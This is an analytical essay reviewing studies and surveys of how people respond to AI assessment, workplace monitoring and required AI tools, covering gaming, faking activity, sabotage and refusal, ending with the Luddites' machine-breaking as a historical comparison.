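Applicants change their behaviour for software even when nobody has wronged them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Jonas Goergen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse, 2025) found that people who thought AI was assessing them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive or emotional than people who expected a human assessor, because they believed AI rewards analytical traits. This shows how readily people adapt to what they think a system rewards, though it isn't necessarily deception.

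Unfairness affects which system people choose. In *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, Marie-Pierre Dargnies, Rustamdjan Hakimov and Dorothea Kübler had workers do paid tasks and then choose whether a human manager or an algorithm would decide which of two workers to hire. Workers chose the manager more often. They became more willing to choose the algorithm when they knew it ignored gender, but explaining how it worked made no such difference. Unlike these workers, real applicants usually can't avoid the algorithm.

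Applicants who are treated unfairly by a screening or lending algorithm can try to improve their qualifications, give up or cheat. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models When Opportunities of Qualification Improvement Exist* (Meric Altug Gemalmaz and Ming Yin, 2024) reports three experiments on the first two responses. Participants repeatedly faced an AI model's decisions and could choose whether to keep dealing with it and whether to invest in improving their chances. They rated the model as less fair when it was biased against their group, but the bias did not change how willing they were to continue or to invest, even when it concerned an obvious protected characteristic.

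This result is some evidence against the resentment argument, because people noticed the unfairness and carried on as before. But the participants had no way to cheat, and they may have had little reason to quit if staying still earned them money. People who feel wronged might react only when they have a way to cheat.

People may be less angry at an algorithm than at a person who behaves the same way. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination*, found that people were less outraged by hiring discrimination when an algorithm was responsible than when a human was, because they saw the algorithm as less motivated by prejudice.

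The clearest evidence that unfair treatment leads to cheating comes from an experiment that did not involve algorithms. In *Fairness and Cheating* (2012), Daniel Houser, Stefan Vetter and Joachim Winter had one person decide how much money to share with another. The recipients then tossed a coin in private and earned more if they reported the winning side. Those who had received little or nothing, and those who said they had been treated unfairly, were more likely to lie about the toss.

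People who received nothing also had less money, so some may have lied to make up the loss. Either way, they took the money from the experimenters, who had not short-changed them. If applicants behave like this, someone whom one company's software has rejected unfairly may cheat the next company's software, so an employer that treats its applicants well could still face gaming that other employers provoked.

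## Evading workplace monitoring

Employees usually have to resign to escape software that tracks their work, whereas job applicants who object to an AI interview can try another employer. Employees also spend months or years under the same system, so they have time to learn its weaknesses, and they know who installed it. If people attack systems because someone imposed them, there should be many examples in monitored workplaces.

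Monitoring is also a useful test because employers install it partly to catch people who break rules. It raises the expected penalty, so workers who cared only about gain should misbehave less when monitored. If workers misbehave more, monitoring must also have some other effect, such as lowering their guilt or making it more satisfying to hit back.

### Feeling less responsible

Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023), in *Stripped of agency*, found more misbehaviour among monitored workers in a survey of over 100 employees and then in an experiment with about 200. Mellor (2022), in *Monitoring your employees at work may actually make them slack off*, reports that the monitored employees in the survey were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose.

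The survey alone can't show that monitoring caused any of this. An employer may install cameras because of thefts, and a strict, unpleasant employer may both monitor its staff and give them other reasons to misbehave.

The experiment is better evidence. The researchers gave employees a series of tasks and told half of the employees they would be under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more than the others, although they had more reason to fear getting caught.

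Thiel and colleagues explain this by a shift in responsibility rather than by anger. People under surveillance feel less control over their own choices, so they shift responsibility for their conduct to whoever is watching and do things they would normally consider wrong. An employee might think, for example, that the system would stop them if taking a longer break were really a problem. In the earlier rule for when an attack seems worth it, this shift lowers guilt and leaves the satisfaction from hitting back unchanged.

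Fair treatment reduced the effect. EQ Consultants' *Monitoring employees makes them more likely to break rules*, which reposts the researchers' own summary, explains that employees who felt fairly treated were less likely to lose their sense of responsibility. This resembles Tyler's theory of procedural justice, but fairness here means how the company treats its staff in general. A company that has treated its staff fairly might therefore impose a monitoring system without consulting anyone and still avoid much of the harm. The result doesn't show that employees were reacting to whether the company had a right to monitor them.

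Thiel has also described the reaction as closer to grievance. In BRINK News' *Are You Happy to Be Electronically Monitored by Your Company?*, he explains that monitored employees feel they have lost control and privacy, which makes the workplace seem less just. He told Cowboy State Daily, in *Monitoring Workers A Growing Trend, But Wyoming Researcher Finds It Often Backfires* (2022), that monitored employees conclude that the company doesn't trust or value them, and ask themselves "why should I do good work?"

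Of these two accounts, only grievance gives employees a reason to harm the employer when they gain nothing by it. The survey doesn't show which account is right, because it includes both stealing equipment, which enriches the thief, and damaging property, which usually earns nothing. The researchers advise employers to consult staff before monitoring them, but the experiment didn't test whether consultation would have reduced the cheating. It compared people under surveillance with people who were not, and nobody had a say in whether they were monitored.

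How managers use the data may also matter. In two later studies, reported in *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust*, Thiel, McClean and colleagues (2024) found that employees performed worse and broke more rules when supervisors used monitoring to control them than when supervisors used the data for developmental feedback.

### Human and automated watchers

Employees might object more to an AI monitor than to a supervisor who watches them just as closely. Schlund and Zitek tested this in four experiments, reported in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (2024).

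In the first study, 107 people recalled one occasion when AI had monitored and evaluated them and another when a person had. In the second and third, students and others at a university joined a video call and thought up ideas for a theme park. Some believed that an AI was monitoring them, and others believed that a research assistant was. After three minutes, the monitor told them that they weren't producing enough ideas, and they then worked alone for five minutes on attractions for the park. The "AI" was an account the experimenters had created, so people were reacting to what they believed about it. In the fourth, 814 people imagined working in telephone sales for a company that analysed a sample of their calls.

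The table gives the results. For the fourth experiment, it includes only people whose imaginary employer used the calls to evaluate them. The effect size *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and φ is a correlation between two yes-or-no measures.

| Experiment | Measure | AI monitor | Human monitor | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sense of autonomy, out of 7 | 2.81 | 3.32 | *d* = −0.32 |
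| 1 | Desire to resist, out of 7 | 3.54 | 2.93 | *d* = 0.31 |
| 2 | Criticised the monitoring | 30.9% | 6.6% | φ = 0.31 |
| 2 | Ideas produced | 6.07 | 8.37 | *d* = −0.52 |
| 3 | Sense of autonomy, out of 7 | 3.91 | 4.61 | *d* = −0.70 |
| 3 | Criticised the monitoring | 11.7% | 0% | φ = 0.25 |
| 3 | Ideas produced | 6.18 | 7.74 | *d* = −0.43 |
| 4 | Sense of autonomy, out of 7 | 2.49 | 2.85 | *d* = −0.30 |
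| 4 | Intention to quit, out of 7 | 5.20 | 4.92 | *d* = 0.18 |

The second experiment was flawed because the research assistant dropped in and spoke to people, while the AI stayed throughout and sent text. In the third, which removed these differences, people still criticised the AI more and produced fewer ideas for it. The difference in intention to quit was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

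Only the criticism and the number of ideas were behaviour, and neither is clearly adversarial. People criticised the monitoring openly, when the researchers invited feedback. Those who produced fewer ideas may have been holding back, or they may have found it hard to concentrate. Schlund and Zitek had expected a loss of autonomy to explain the drop, as reactance theory would suggest, but people who felt less autonomous did not produce significantly fewer ideas (p = 0.86).

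The first experiment's measure of desire to resist comes closest to measuring evasion. It averages how much people wanted to criticise the monitoring, game it, avoid it and find an organisation that didn't use it. Only gaming is necessarily adversarial, and someone could score fairly high without wanting to game the monitoring. The mean score was below the scale's midpoint for both kinds of monitor, so people overall leaned slightly against resisting.

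The fourth experiment also varied the purpose of the monitoring. Among people who read that the company would analyse their calls to give them feedback for their own development, intention to quit averaged 4.34 with an AI monitor and 4.55 with a human one, which was not a significant difference. Presenting AI monitoring as developmental feedback rather than evaluation lowered the intention to quit by 0.86 points, about three times the gap between AI and human monitors when the purpose was evaluation.

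This fits Schnedler and Vadovic's finding that people react less badly to control that has an obvious justification. The employees in the story still had no say in the monitoring and no way to refuse it, but they could believe it was partly for their benefit. Schlund and Zitek warn that an employer who promises help and then uses the data for evaluation may face a severe backlash.

### When people prefer software

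In five experiments, Raveendhran and Fast (2021, *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*) found that people were more willing to accept tracking by technology alone than tracking that involved a person. With technology alone, they worried less that anyone would think badly of them, and so expected to feel freer.

Schlund and Zitek suggest that the two sets of results differ because the tracking served different purposes. When people receive feedback for their own use, software gives them information without the unwelcome judgement of a human observer. If a smartwatch fails to count a bicycle ride, its owner can ignore the mistake. People can't ignore such mistakes when the data determines their pay, and they may worry that software will misread their actions because it doesn't take the circumstances into account. They often assume, perhaps wrongly, that a human would understand those circumstances.

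The fourth experiment gives this explanation some support. When the purpose was development, people felt slightly more autonomous under AI than under a human, though the difference could be due to chance. But Raveendhran and Fast also varied the stated purpose in one of their experiments, and people still preferred the technology, so the purpose probably isn't the whole explanation.

The studies also used different human comparisons. According to Schlund and Zitek, the earlier work compared an algorithm that collected data and gave feedback itself with one whose data went through a person. Their own experiments compared an AI with an ordinary human observer. People might mind a human observer less than software that records everything for a manager to read, which is a common form of workplace monitoring. Raveendhran and Fast also asked whether people would accept tracking, and people agree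 to tracking more easily when they can refuse it.

People who accept software may still be dishonest with it. Espartel and colleagues found that people worried less about making a bad impression on a chatbot, which partly explained why they were more willing to keep money that wasn't theirs. If employees accept automated tracking for a similar reason, they could prefer it to a supervisor and still deceive it more.

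### Retaliating where nobody checks

In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, Belot and Schröder (2013) observed workers in a real but brief job, hiring 91 students to identify the value and country of origin of euro coins. Each student took home 780 coins worth €114.70 and chose an exact time the next day to return them. The students could therefore work carelessly, return late or steal.

One group received €20 with no checks. The researchers told the other two groups they would check one of the four boxes of coins. One of these groups would lose €1 for more than ten mistakes in that box, and the other would lose €15 for more than two.

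| | No checks | Checks, €1 penalty | Checks, €15 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of mistakes | 10.2 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Average delay | 0.8 minutes | 4.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes |
| Students who stole coins | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 3 of 31 |

The checks improved the work only when the penalty was large, but students in both checked groups were about 35 percentage points more likely to be late than unchecked students. Belot and Schröder think the students were retaliating for being distrusted, and chose lateness because nobody penalised it, whereas careless work could cost them money and theft is a crime. The size of the penalty made almost no difference to how many came late, which suggests that they minded the checking itself more than the money they might lose.

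Extra care with the coins doesn't explain the delays. Students facing the €1 penalty reported working about as long as those without checks (113 minutes against 112) but were late more often. A less emotional explanation is that the researchers implied punctuality didn't matter much by announcing a check on mistakes. The checked students also had to return another day for part of their pay, so some may have resented the inconvenience more than the distrust.

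The finding on theft is weaker than it looks because there were only three thieves in each group. An experiment of this size could reliably detect a change only if theft roughly quadrupled. The thieves also seemed to be motivated by money, since they mostly took rare coins that collectors would pay extra for.

This result suggests that resentment of a monitor may affect the parts of a job that the monitor doesn't cover. It is not an example of adversarial use of an AI system, because the students didn't try to defeat the checks and the people checking were human. A manager looking only at the checked work would have concluded that the €15 penalty was a success, and an employer who counts only attempts to fool its software could underestimate the harm the software has done.

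### Tricks in the warehouse

The Amazon warehouse workers whom Cheon and Erickson interviewed had many reasons for resentment. Their rate, the number of items they handled per hour, counted the time they spent on breaks and could fall when a conveyor belt stopped. One worker complained of losing an hour on the record for clocking out a minute late. A few minutes without a scan could lead to questions from a manager, and workers said two hours of unexplained inactivity could lead to dismissal. Many felt managers treated them as numbers.

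Workers responded with what they called tricks, such as recording their work in a way that made it look faster, choosing easier items first, or covering for a colleague who had stepped away. Cheon and Erickson divide these responses into three groups. Most workers exploited flaws in the system to keep up a high rate. Some broke rules out of managers' sight, for example by sitting down on a box. A few avoided the system altogether, such as by clocking in from somewhere else.

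The last group rejected the system most fully, but also had the most to gain, since they were claiming pay for time they hadn't worked. None of the tricks seem intended to damage Amazon at the worker's own expense. If resentment were the main motive, we would expect at least some workers to corrupt the records or slow the work down even when they gained nothing from it.

One worker said managers also edited records to hide hours that would have made their own performance look poor. Managers had far more control over the system than workers did, so their edits suggest that people game a measure when their job depends on it, whether or not they are the ones being monitored.

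Still, gain and grievance are hard to separate as motives here. A worker who stretches a break by a minute gains that time, but may also feel entitled to it because the system counts breaks against them. Cheon and Erickson suspect that workers held back some of their tricks, and these may have been the more hostile ones. Many people also refused to be interviewed, some because they thought the researcher worked for Amazon.

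The interviews can't show how common the tricks are, either. Cheon and Erickson recruited all 16 workers from online communities where people discuss how the tracking works, so they probably knew more tricks than most workers.

### Pretending to be busy

The office equivalent is making a computer look active while nobody is using it. Employees faked activity long before AI monitoring. Raveendhran and Fast cite research from 2000 on employees who gave a false impression of doing what their employers tracked.

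Some employers dismiss people for faking activity. Bloomberg reported in June 2024 that the American bank Wells Fargo had fired more than a dozen employees after investigating claims that they had simulated keyboard activity. Dismissal counts include only people who were caught, while surveys may overcount, as with hidden text in resumes, because respondents may interpret the question broadly. One person might count leaving a document open during lunch as faking activity, and another might count only the use of a device designed for it.

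People could fake activity for at least three reasons, and an employer could tell the reasons apart by what makes the faking stop. Some people want free time, and will continue for as long as they can get away with it. Others are doing work the software doesn't detect, such as reading on paper or talking to a colleague, and should stop faking activity once the employer measures their work properly. A third group resents the monitoring, and should fake less if the employer consults them about it, even if the measure stays the same.

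Evading monitoring can even help the employer. Ethan Bernstein (2012) studied a Chinese mobile phone factory where workers hid faster methods from their managers to avoid having to explain themselves. When curtains blocked the view of some production lines, output on those lines rose by 10–15%, as workers used the privacy to work better.

Managers often take hiding as a sign of guilt. Michel Anteby and Curtis Chan (2018) described a cycle among American airport security staff. The staff disliked constant surveillance and tried to stay out of sight, which managers took as a reason to watch them more closely. The same could happen in offices if faked activity leads employers to install more intrusive software. Researchers who surveyed a workplace after several rounds would find heavy monitoring and a lot of evasion, but could not easily tell which came first.

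### From attitudes to evasion

Perceived legitimacy clearly affects how employees feel about monitoring, and probably how they behave at work. But there is limited evidence that employees evade monitoring because they consider it illegitimate.

Employees' attitudes toward monitoring are easy to change. Raveendhran and Fast cite a 2018 Gartner survey in which 30% of employees were willing to let their employer track personal data, and 50% were willing if the employer explained the purpose. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, by Ravid, White and colleagues, also found more positive attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive.

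*Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) is the study that deals most directly with legitimacy. It reports a three-wave survey of 435 European crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Workers who perceived more algorithmic surveillance had less trust, saw less fairness and worried more about privacy. These judgements were related to whether workers intended to comply with, alter or resist the surveillance. The damage to trust and perceived fairness was greater among workers who thought the system ignored the context of their work.

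The resentment argument predicts this pattern, and the evidence comes from people who do such work for a living. Surveying them three times also gives a better idea of what came first than a single survey would. But no one assigned the workers to more or less surveillance, and naturally suspicious people may both notice more of it and be more inclined to resist.

The study also treats trust, fairness and privacy concerns together as judgements of legitimacy. *Algorithmic control and gig workers* (2021) does much the same for Uber drivers, but with autonomy in place of trust. These measures are broader than perceived legitimacy in the sense used here, because a worker could worry about privacy and still accept that the platform has a right to monitor the work it pays for. The outcomes are also intentions, which workers may not act on when they could lose their income.

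*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) provides the best overall estimate of the link between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour, which includes working less than agreed, wasting resources and mistreating colleagues. Across 11 samples with 2,815 people in total, monitored employees did slightly more of this, with a correlation of 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.16).

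A correlation of 0.09 is small. If a company monitored half of a large workforce, and misconduct followed a bell curve, about 54% of the monitored half would misbehave more than the typical employee, compared with 46% of the other half. All the samples relied on reports from employees or their co-workers, and only one came from a laboratory. The pooled studies also include work by Thiel, so the estimate does not independently confirm the results in *Stripped of agency*.

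Even a small positive correlation between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour counts against the idea that monitoring simply deters misconduct. Siegel and colleagues also found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, with a correlation of −0.01 across 32 samples. But counterproductive behaviour includes far more than evading a monitor, and they had too few studies to test whether it varied with the stated purpose of monitoring. Their estimate therefore doesn't show whether monitoring leads to less misconduct when employees consider it legitimate.

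Studies also differ widely around this average. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlations have a standard deviation of 0.16, so about two-thirds of them should lie between −0.07 and 0.25. Monitoring seems to be associated with less misconduct in some settings and considerably more in others. Given what Thiel and colleagues found, fair treatment could explain some of this variation, but so could the type of job, the penalties and how easily people can fool the system.

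Studies of existing workforces may underestimate how much resentment and evasion result from monitoring because, as in hiring, some of the people who object most may already have left. Schlund and Zitek's participants said they would think about quitting, and employers dismiss some of the workers they catch cheating.

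## Refusing and sabotaging AI tools that employers require

Monitoring software can track employees without their cooperation, but an AI assistant is useful only if they work with it. They can ignore it, give it bad data, or make its results look worse than they are. The Rutgers survey found that many employees have no choice about such tools. If imposing AI makes people attack it, sabotage should be common where employers require it.

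*Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the widely repeated figure that 29% of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. The figure comes from a survey by Writer, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence. But the survey defined sabotage much more broadly than intentional damage.

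### Who admitted to sabotage

Writer and Workplace Intelligence surveyed 1,200 employees and 1,200 senior executives between December 2025 and January 2026. Writer (2026) reports that 44% of Gen Z employees admitted to sabotage. Among executives, 76% called employee sabotage a serious threat to their company's future, 60% planned to lay off employees who can't or won't use AI, and 77% warned that employees who refuse to become proficient would miss out on promotions. Many employees seem unaware of the danger, since only 27% thought they could lose their job for refusing to use AI, according to EMARKETER's *Gen Z workers undermine, sabotage company AI plans*.

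The survey included only employees who already used generative AI at work, so it left out people who refuse to use it, and these may include the strongest objectors. It also mixed people whose employer requires AI with people who chose to use it, so the 29% is not a rate of sabotage against imposed tools.

The overall sabotage figure also depends on how many of the employees surveyed were Gen Z. Writer's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026) puts Gen Z at 20% of all 2,400 respondents, or about 480 people. If nearly all of them were employees rather than executives, they made up 40% of the employees, and only about 19% of the older employees admitted to sabotage. At the same rates, the overall figure would have been about 24% if Gen Z had made up 20% of the employees.

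There is also no good evidence that sabotage is growing. A year earlier, 31% of employees had admitted to it, according to Writer's *Generative AI adoption in the enterprise* (2025), though that survey covered only 800 employees, all in the United States. EMARKETER compares the 44% for Gen Z with 41% the year before, but the earlier report's main text gives 41% for Gen Z and millennials together, so the two figures may describe different age groups.

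### What counted as sabotage

ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* lists some of the acts that the 2026 survey counted, including opting out of AI training, ignoring company guidelines, refusing to use tools, and tampering with performance metrics so that AI seems to underperform. Wilkins's *Gen Z Sabotaging AI at Work So It Won't Take Their Job* also lists using poor AI output without fixing it.

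The 2025 report gives figures for individual acts:

| Act | Employees admitting it in 2025 | What it usually is |
|---|---|---|
| Entering company information into an unapproved AI tool | 27% | A workaround, often careless |
| Using AI tools the employer doesn't permit | 20% | A workaround |
| Not reporting a known AI security leak | 16% | Neglect |
| Refusing to use AI tools or their output | About 10% (see below) | Refusal |
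| Refusing AI training | About 10% (see below) | Refusal |
| Deliberately producing poor output | About 10% (see below) | Sabotage |
| Tampering with metrics to make AI look bad | About 10% (see below) | Sabotage |

The report puts the last four acts in one sentence, which could mean that one in ten workers did each of them or that one in ten did at least one. If one in ten did at least one, at most 10% of employees committed sabotage in the narrow sense. If one in ten did each, the figure is between 10% and 20%, depending on how many people both produced poor output and tampered with metrics. It would probably be nearer 10%, because the seven percentages in the table would add up to about 103% while only 31% of employees admitted to anything, an average of more than three acts per person who admitted to sabotage.

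The most common acts are weak evidence of hostility to AI. An employee who pastes a client's contract into ChatGPT may be creating a serious security risk, but they probably do it because they want help with the contract. In the 2025 survey, 35% of employees were paying for AI tools themselves because their employer didn't provide the ones they wanted. Fortune (2026) quotes analyst Keith Kirkpatrick, who argues that people use unapproved tools to make up for the failings of approved ones. Of the executives surveyed, 62% thought the risk of unapproved AI was overstated compared with the risk of not using AI.

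If the 31% includes everyone who did anything on the list, most of that figure comes from the 27% of employees who had put company information into an unapproved tool. Only about 4% of employees could have done something else on the list without also doing that.

The 2026 figures don't fit this simple way of counting. Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reports that 35% of employees had entered proprietary information into public AI tools, more than the 29% who admitted to sabotage. At least 6% of employees must therefore have done this without counting as saboteurs. Perhaps employees answered two questions about it, one neutral and one describing it as a way of working against the company's strategy, and fewer said yes to the second. In that case, the 29% would measure hostility somewhat better than the list of acts suggests.

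Self-reports may also understate or overstate sabotage. Employees could lose their jobs for tampering with metrics, so some may have hidden it even in an anonymous survey. But surveys can overstate rare behaviour, as with hidden text in resumes. Nobody seems to have checked the admissions of sabotage against company records.

### Bypassing tools and pretending to use them

WalkMe, a company owned by the software firm SAP that helps businesses get employees to use new technology, surveyed 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries. In *Most of you are rejecting AI*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past 30 days and done the work manually, and that another 33% hadn't used AI at all. He combines the groups and concludes that roughly eight in ten workers are avoiding or rejecting AI.

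HRreview's *Workers ‘ignore AI tools and stick with manual tasks’ despite heavy investment* explains that the 54% had bypassed the tools at least once in the month. That includes anyone who used AI for a hundred emails and wrote one themselves, so treating the figure as a sign of revolt exaggerates ordinary behaviour. Even someone who bypasses the tool every day is only avoiding it, not sabotaging it.

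In a survey of 1,005 American workers in June 2026, Software Finder, a company that helps businesses choose software, found that 13% had pretended to use AI while doing the task manually. eWeek reports a similar figure of 16% from a recruitment firm's survey of 1,047 professionals. This comes closer to adversarial use, because the employee is deceiving whoever tracks AI use. But it is gaming rather than sabotage, because faked use makes the rollout look more successful than it is. An employee who wanted the company to abandon the tool would want the usage figures to look bad.

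People who fake AI use often seem to be under pressure. In the Software Finder survey, 39% had felt pressure to appear engaged with a tool they rarely used, and 24% would feel uncomfortable telling their manager that they would rather not use a new AI tool. Executives' threats could have the same effect, because people who could lose a promotion by refusing openly may pretend to comply, whether or not they resent the threat.

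Some of the survey's other results are weaker evidence of hostility than they seem. The half of workers whom Lichtenberg describes as "actively resisting" AI includes people who said they would wait and see. Only 16% thought companies were adopting AI for business value alone. The other 84% named hype, competition or a mix of reasons, and for some of them the mix may have included business value.

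Some workers exaggerate their AI skills to impress colleagues, which neither involves avoiding AI nor makes any AI system fail. *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covers a later WalkMe survey of 2,037 American workers, in which 28.3% admitted to pretending to know AI in a meeting, down from 45.2% a year earlier. In the same survey, Gen Z workers were much more likely than baby boomers to admit to exaggerating their AI skills (45% against 13%), so part of their high sabotage figure could come from being more willing to admit things.

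### Fear of AI and misconduct at work

Academic research has mostly studied whether people who fear that AI will replace them behave worse at work. *Assist me or replace me?* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 327 Chinese employees who worked with AI in industries such as manufacturing, education and sales. It measured six kinds of counterproductive behaviour and "AI awareness", meaning how much people worry that AI will replace them.

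Each one-point increase in employees' worry on a five-point scale was associated with a 0.45-point increase in the misconduct they reported, after controlling for differences such as age, income and industry. The correlation between worry and misconduct was 0.63, about seven times the average correlation that Siegel and colleagues found between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour.

This comparison exaggerates how much fear matters, because Bai and colleagues asked people about their worries and their conduct in the same questionnaire. Someone who was in a bad mood or tends to agree with negative statements would score high on both. Causation might also run the other way, since employees who slack off have good reason to expect the company to replace them.

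The misconduct was also mild. The questions covered taking unnecessary breaks, working slowly, doing unrelated tasks, not working to the best of one's ability, and criticising the company or its policies. None covered damaging an AI system, and criticising a policy is open protest. The study therefore links fear of AI to general disengagement at work more than to sabotage.

Bai and colleagues also tested why fear might lead to misconduct. Emotional exhaustion alone accounted for about 19% of the link. A weaker "psychological contract", the sense that the company will reward loyalty and hard work, accounted for 8%, and the two combined accounted for another 5%. A weaker psychological contract is the closest to a grievance, because employees may feel that an employer who replaces them is breaking a promise. But the study measured it with questions about promotion, teamwork and rewards, not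 about whether the company had introduced AI fairly.

Frightened employees may also keep what they know to themselves. *When robot knocks, knowledge locks* describes hiding knowledge as a way for employees to protect their own interests when AI threatens their jobs. This could damage AI systems more than long breaks do, because many companies want employees to teach AI agents how to do their work. WalkMe's chief executive, Dan Adika, told Lichtenberg that employees who teach the agents are putting "a sword on your neck", since a manager might then need three people instead of ten. Declining to contribute would still be refusal rather than sabotage.

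*How AI Awareness Impacts Employee Adaptive Performance* points out that researchers derived the concept of AI awareness from job insecurity, and so have focused on the threat from AI. This makes AI awareness a poor proxy for perceived legitimacy, because an employee can fear losing their job to AI and still accept the company's right to use it.

### Required and voluntary use

A better test of the resentment argument would compare employees who must use a tool with employees who may use it. *When Less Is More* (2026) studies a large medical-device firm that tried both in turn. The firm gave an AI assistant to roughly 5,000 employees. Few used it voluntarily, so the firm required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month and fined those who didn't. The firm later lowered the target at different times in different branches, so the study could compare branches with stricter and looser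 requirements in the same period. Lowering the target reduced the number of queries and changed what people used the AI for.

Under such a rule, employees can game the target by sending queries they don't need. Take a hypothetical employee who has real uses for 60 queries a month. If the target drops from 200 to 100, they need only 40 extra queries to avoid the fine, instead of 140. Even an employee with no grievance would therefore send fewer unneeded queries, so a drop in these queries wouldn't show that employees resented the higher target.

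The branches also differed only in how much use the firm required. Employees in every branch faced a target, and the change gave them no say in setting it. To test for resentment, the firm could have let some branches choose between two equally demanding rules and assigned the same rules to others. Both groups would then have had the same incentive to pad their queries, so more padding in the branches without a choice would be better evidence of a grievance.

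Consultation can itself be compulsory, which also complicates comparisons between rollouts with and without it. *Gradual Voluntary Participation* (2026), a framework for involving journalists in decisions about AI, describes workplaces where taking part is officially voluntary but affects performance evaluations, or where people must use a tool without any meaningful way to give feedback. Employees who have to attend meetings about a tool that management has already chosen get extra work but no say in the decision. A study that counted those meetings as consultation could wrongly conclude that consulting people doesn't help.

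### Fear, bad tools and anger

Employees might work against a required tool because they fear for their jobs, because they think the tool is bad, or because they are angry about how the company introduced it. Only the anger bears directly on legitimacy. Writer's 2025 report gives the reasons of those who admitted to sabotage:

| Reason | Share | Closest motive |
|---|---|---|
| AI diminishes my value or creativity | 33% | Fear, or possibly anger |
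| I don't want AI to take over my job | 28% | Fear |
| AI has too many security issues | 28% | Bad tool |
| My company's AI tools are low-quality | 28% | Bad tool |
| AI is adding to my workload | 24% | Bad tool |
| My company's AI strategy is poorly executed | 22% | Bad management, or possibly anger |
| AI is inherently biased and unethical | 20% | Objection to AI itself |
| I don't like change | 17% | General reluctance |

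The shares add up to 200%, so people gave two reasons on average, and many probably had mixed motives. *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) reports similar answers for 2026: 30% cited fear for their job, 28% security, 26% their value or creativity, and 26% a poorly executed strategy.

Complaints about the tools seem at least as common as fears about jobs. Among hesitant workers in the Software Finder survey, 24% mainly distrusted the AI's output and 18% were mainly concerned about their job. In WalkMe's August survey, only 24.6% of workers said that AI works on the first try, and half had spent longer getting AI to do a task than it would have taken to do it themselves. An employee who avoids a tool because it works poorly may be helping the company. Charles Radclyffe, a software executive quoted by ITPro, argues that much of this "sabotage" is a rational response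 to how companies introduce AI, and that adoption would improve if they fixed the technology or the incentives.

Fear explains the rarer hostile acts better, because making AI look bad could protect someone's job, and this makes sabotage weaker evidence of resentment. A customer who sabotages a chatbot usually gains nothing, so revenge is a plausible motive, but an employee who tampers with a pilot project's results might keep their job. Whether tampering helps them depends on their influence. A member of the only team testing a tool might get the project cancelled, while one person in a company of 10,000 can hardly change its AI strategy. If tampering were just as common among employees without such influence, self-interest would be a less convincing explanation.

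Anger at how the company introduced AI has the least direct support as a motive for sabotage. None of the eight reasons in Writer's list mentions having no say or no right to refuse. The closest is a poorly executed strategy, but an employee could choose that because the training was confusing or the software arrived late. Writer's advice to include employees in the rollout is sensible, but the published reasons don't show that being left out caused the sabotage.

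The widespread belief that companies adopt AI because of hype may be better indirect evidence. Employees who think their bosses are following a fashion see little justification for a compulsory tool, and justification mattered in Schnedler and Vadovic's experiment. Software Finder could check whether these employees fake AI use more often than those who see business value in it. It would need to compare people with similar jobs and similar opinions of the tool, because employees who find AI useless have less reason to use it and are also more likely to think hype drove its adoption.

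## Resistance by people who never chose to be users

Employees who sabotage a required AI tool may be trying to save their jobs. But AI systems also affect people who have no dealings with the operator. A pedestrian shares the pavement with a delivery robot, a driver passes a camera that reads number plates, and an artist learns that a company has trained an image generator on their paintings. Nobody asked for their consent, and they rarely gain financially from kicking the robot or breaking the camera. Their attacks should therefore provide the best test of whether grievance is a motive, although boredom, theft and the excitement of a crowd could still explain many of them.

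### The machine-breakers of 1811 to 1816

The best-known people to attack machinery imposed on them are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. Their wages were at stake, so they were not bystanders, but there is good evidence of what they attacked and spared.

Luddism began among the stocking-makers of Nottinghamshire, who broke roughly 1,000 knitting frames in the first year. Knitters had already used such frames for two centuries, and many rented theirs from merchants called hosiers. The Luddites objected to hosiers who paid less than the customary rate, hired untrained workers, or used wide frames to make cheap stockings of poor quality. In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the historian E. P. Thompson cites a report that Luddites broke four of the six frames in one house and left the two whose owners had not cut wages.

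In Yorkshire, the croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand, objected to the shearing frame itself because it could replace them. In Lancashire, crowds attacked power looms in a year when food was expensive, and some of the unrest there consisted of food riots.

Another historian, Eric Hobsbawm, called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot" in *The Machine Breakers* (1952). Unions were illegal, and workers could put pressure on an employer by damaging his property. Thompson thought the Luddites were also defending what they saw as their rights. The croppers had petitioned Parliament to enforce old laws restricting machinery in the woollen trade, but in 1809 Parliament repealed those laws. In Thompson's view, workers turned to violence when the state withdrew its traditional protections and forced a new economic order on them.

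The Luddites' selectiveness fits both accounts. People might spare some employers because they think only the others have broken the rules, or because they want to reward those who pay more. Individual gain explains the attacks less well. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and a higher rate would have benefited every knitter, including those who stayed at home, so a man who cared only about his own income would have let others take the risk.

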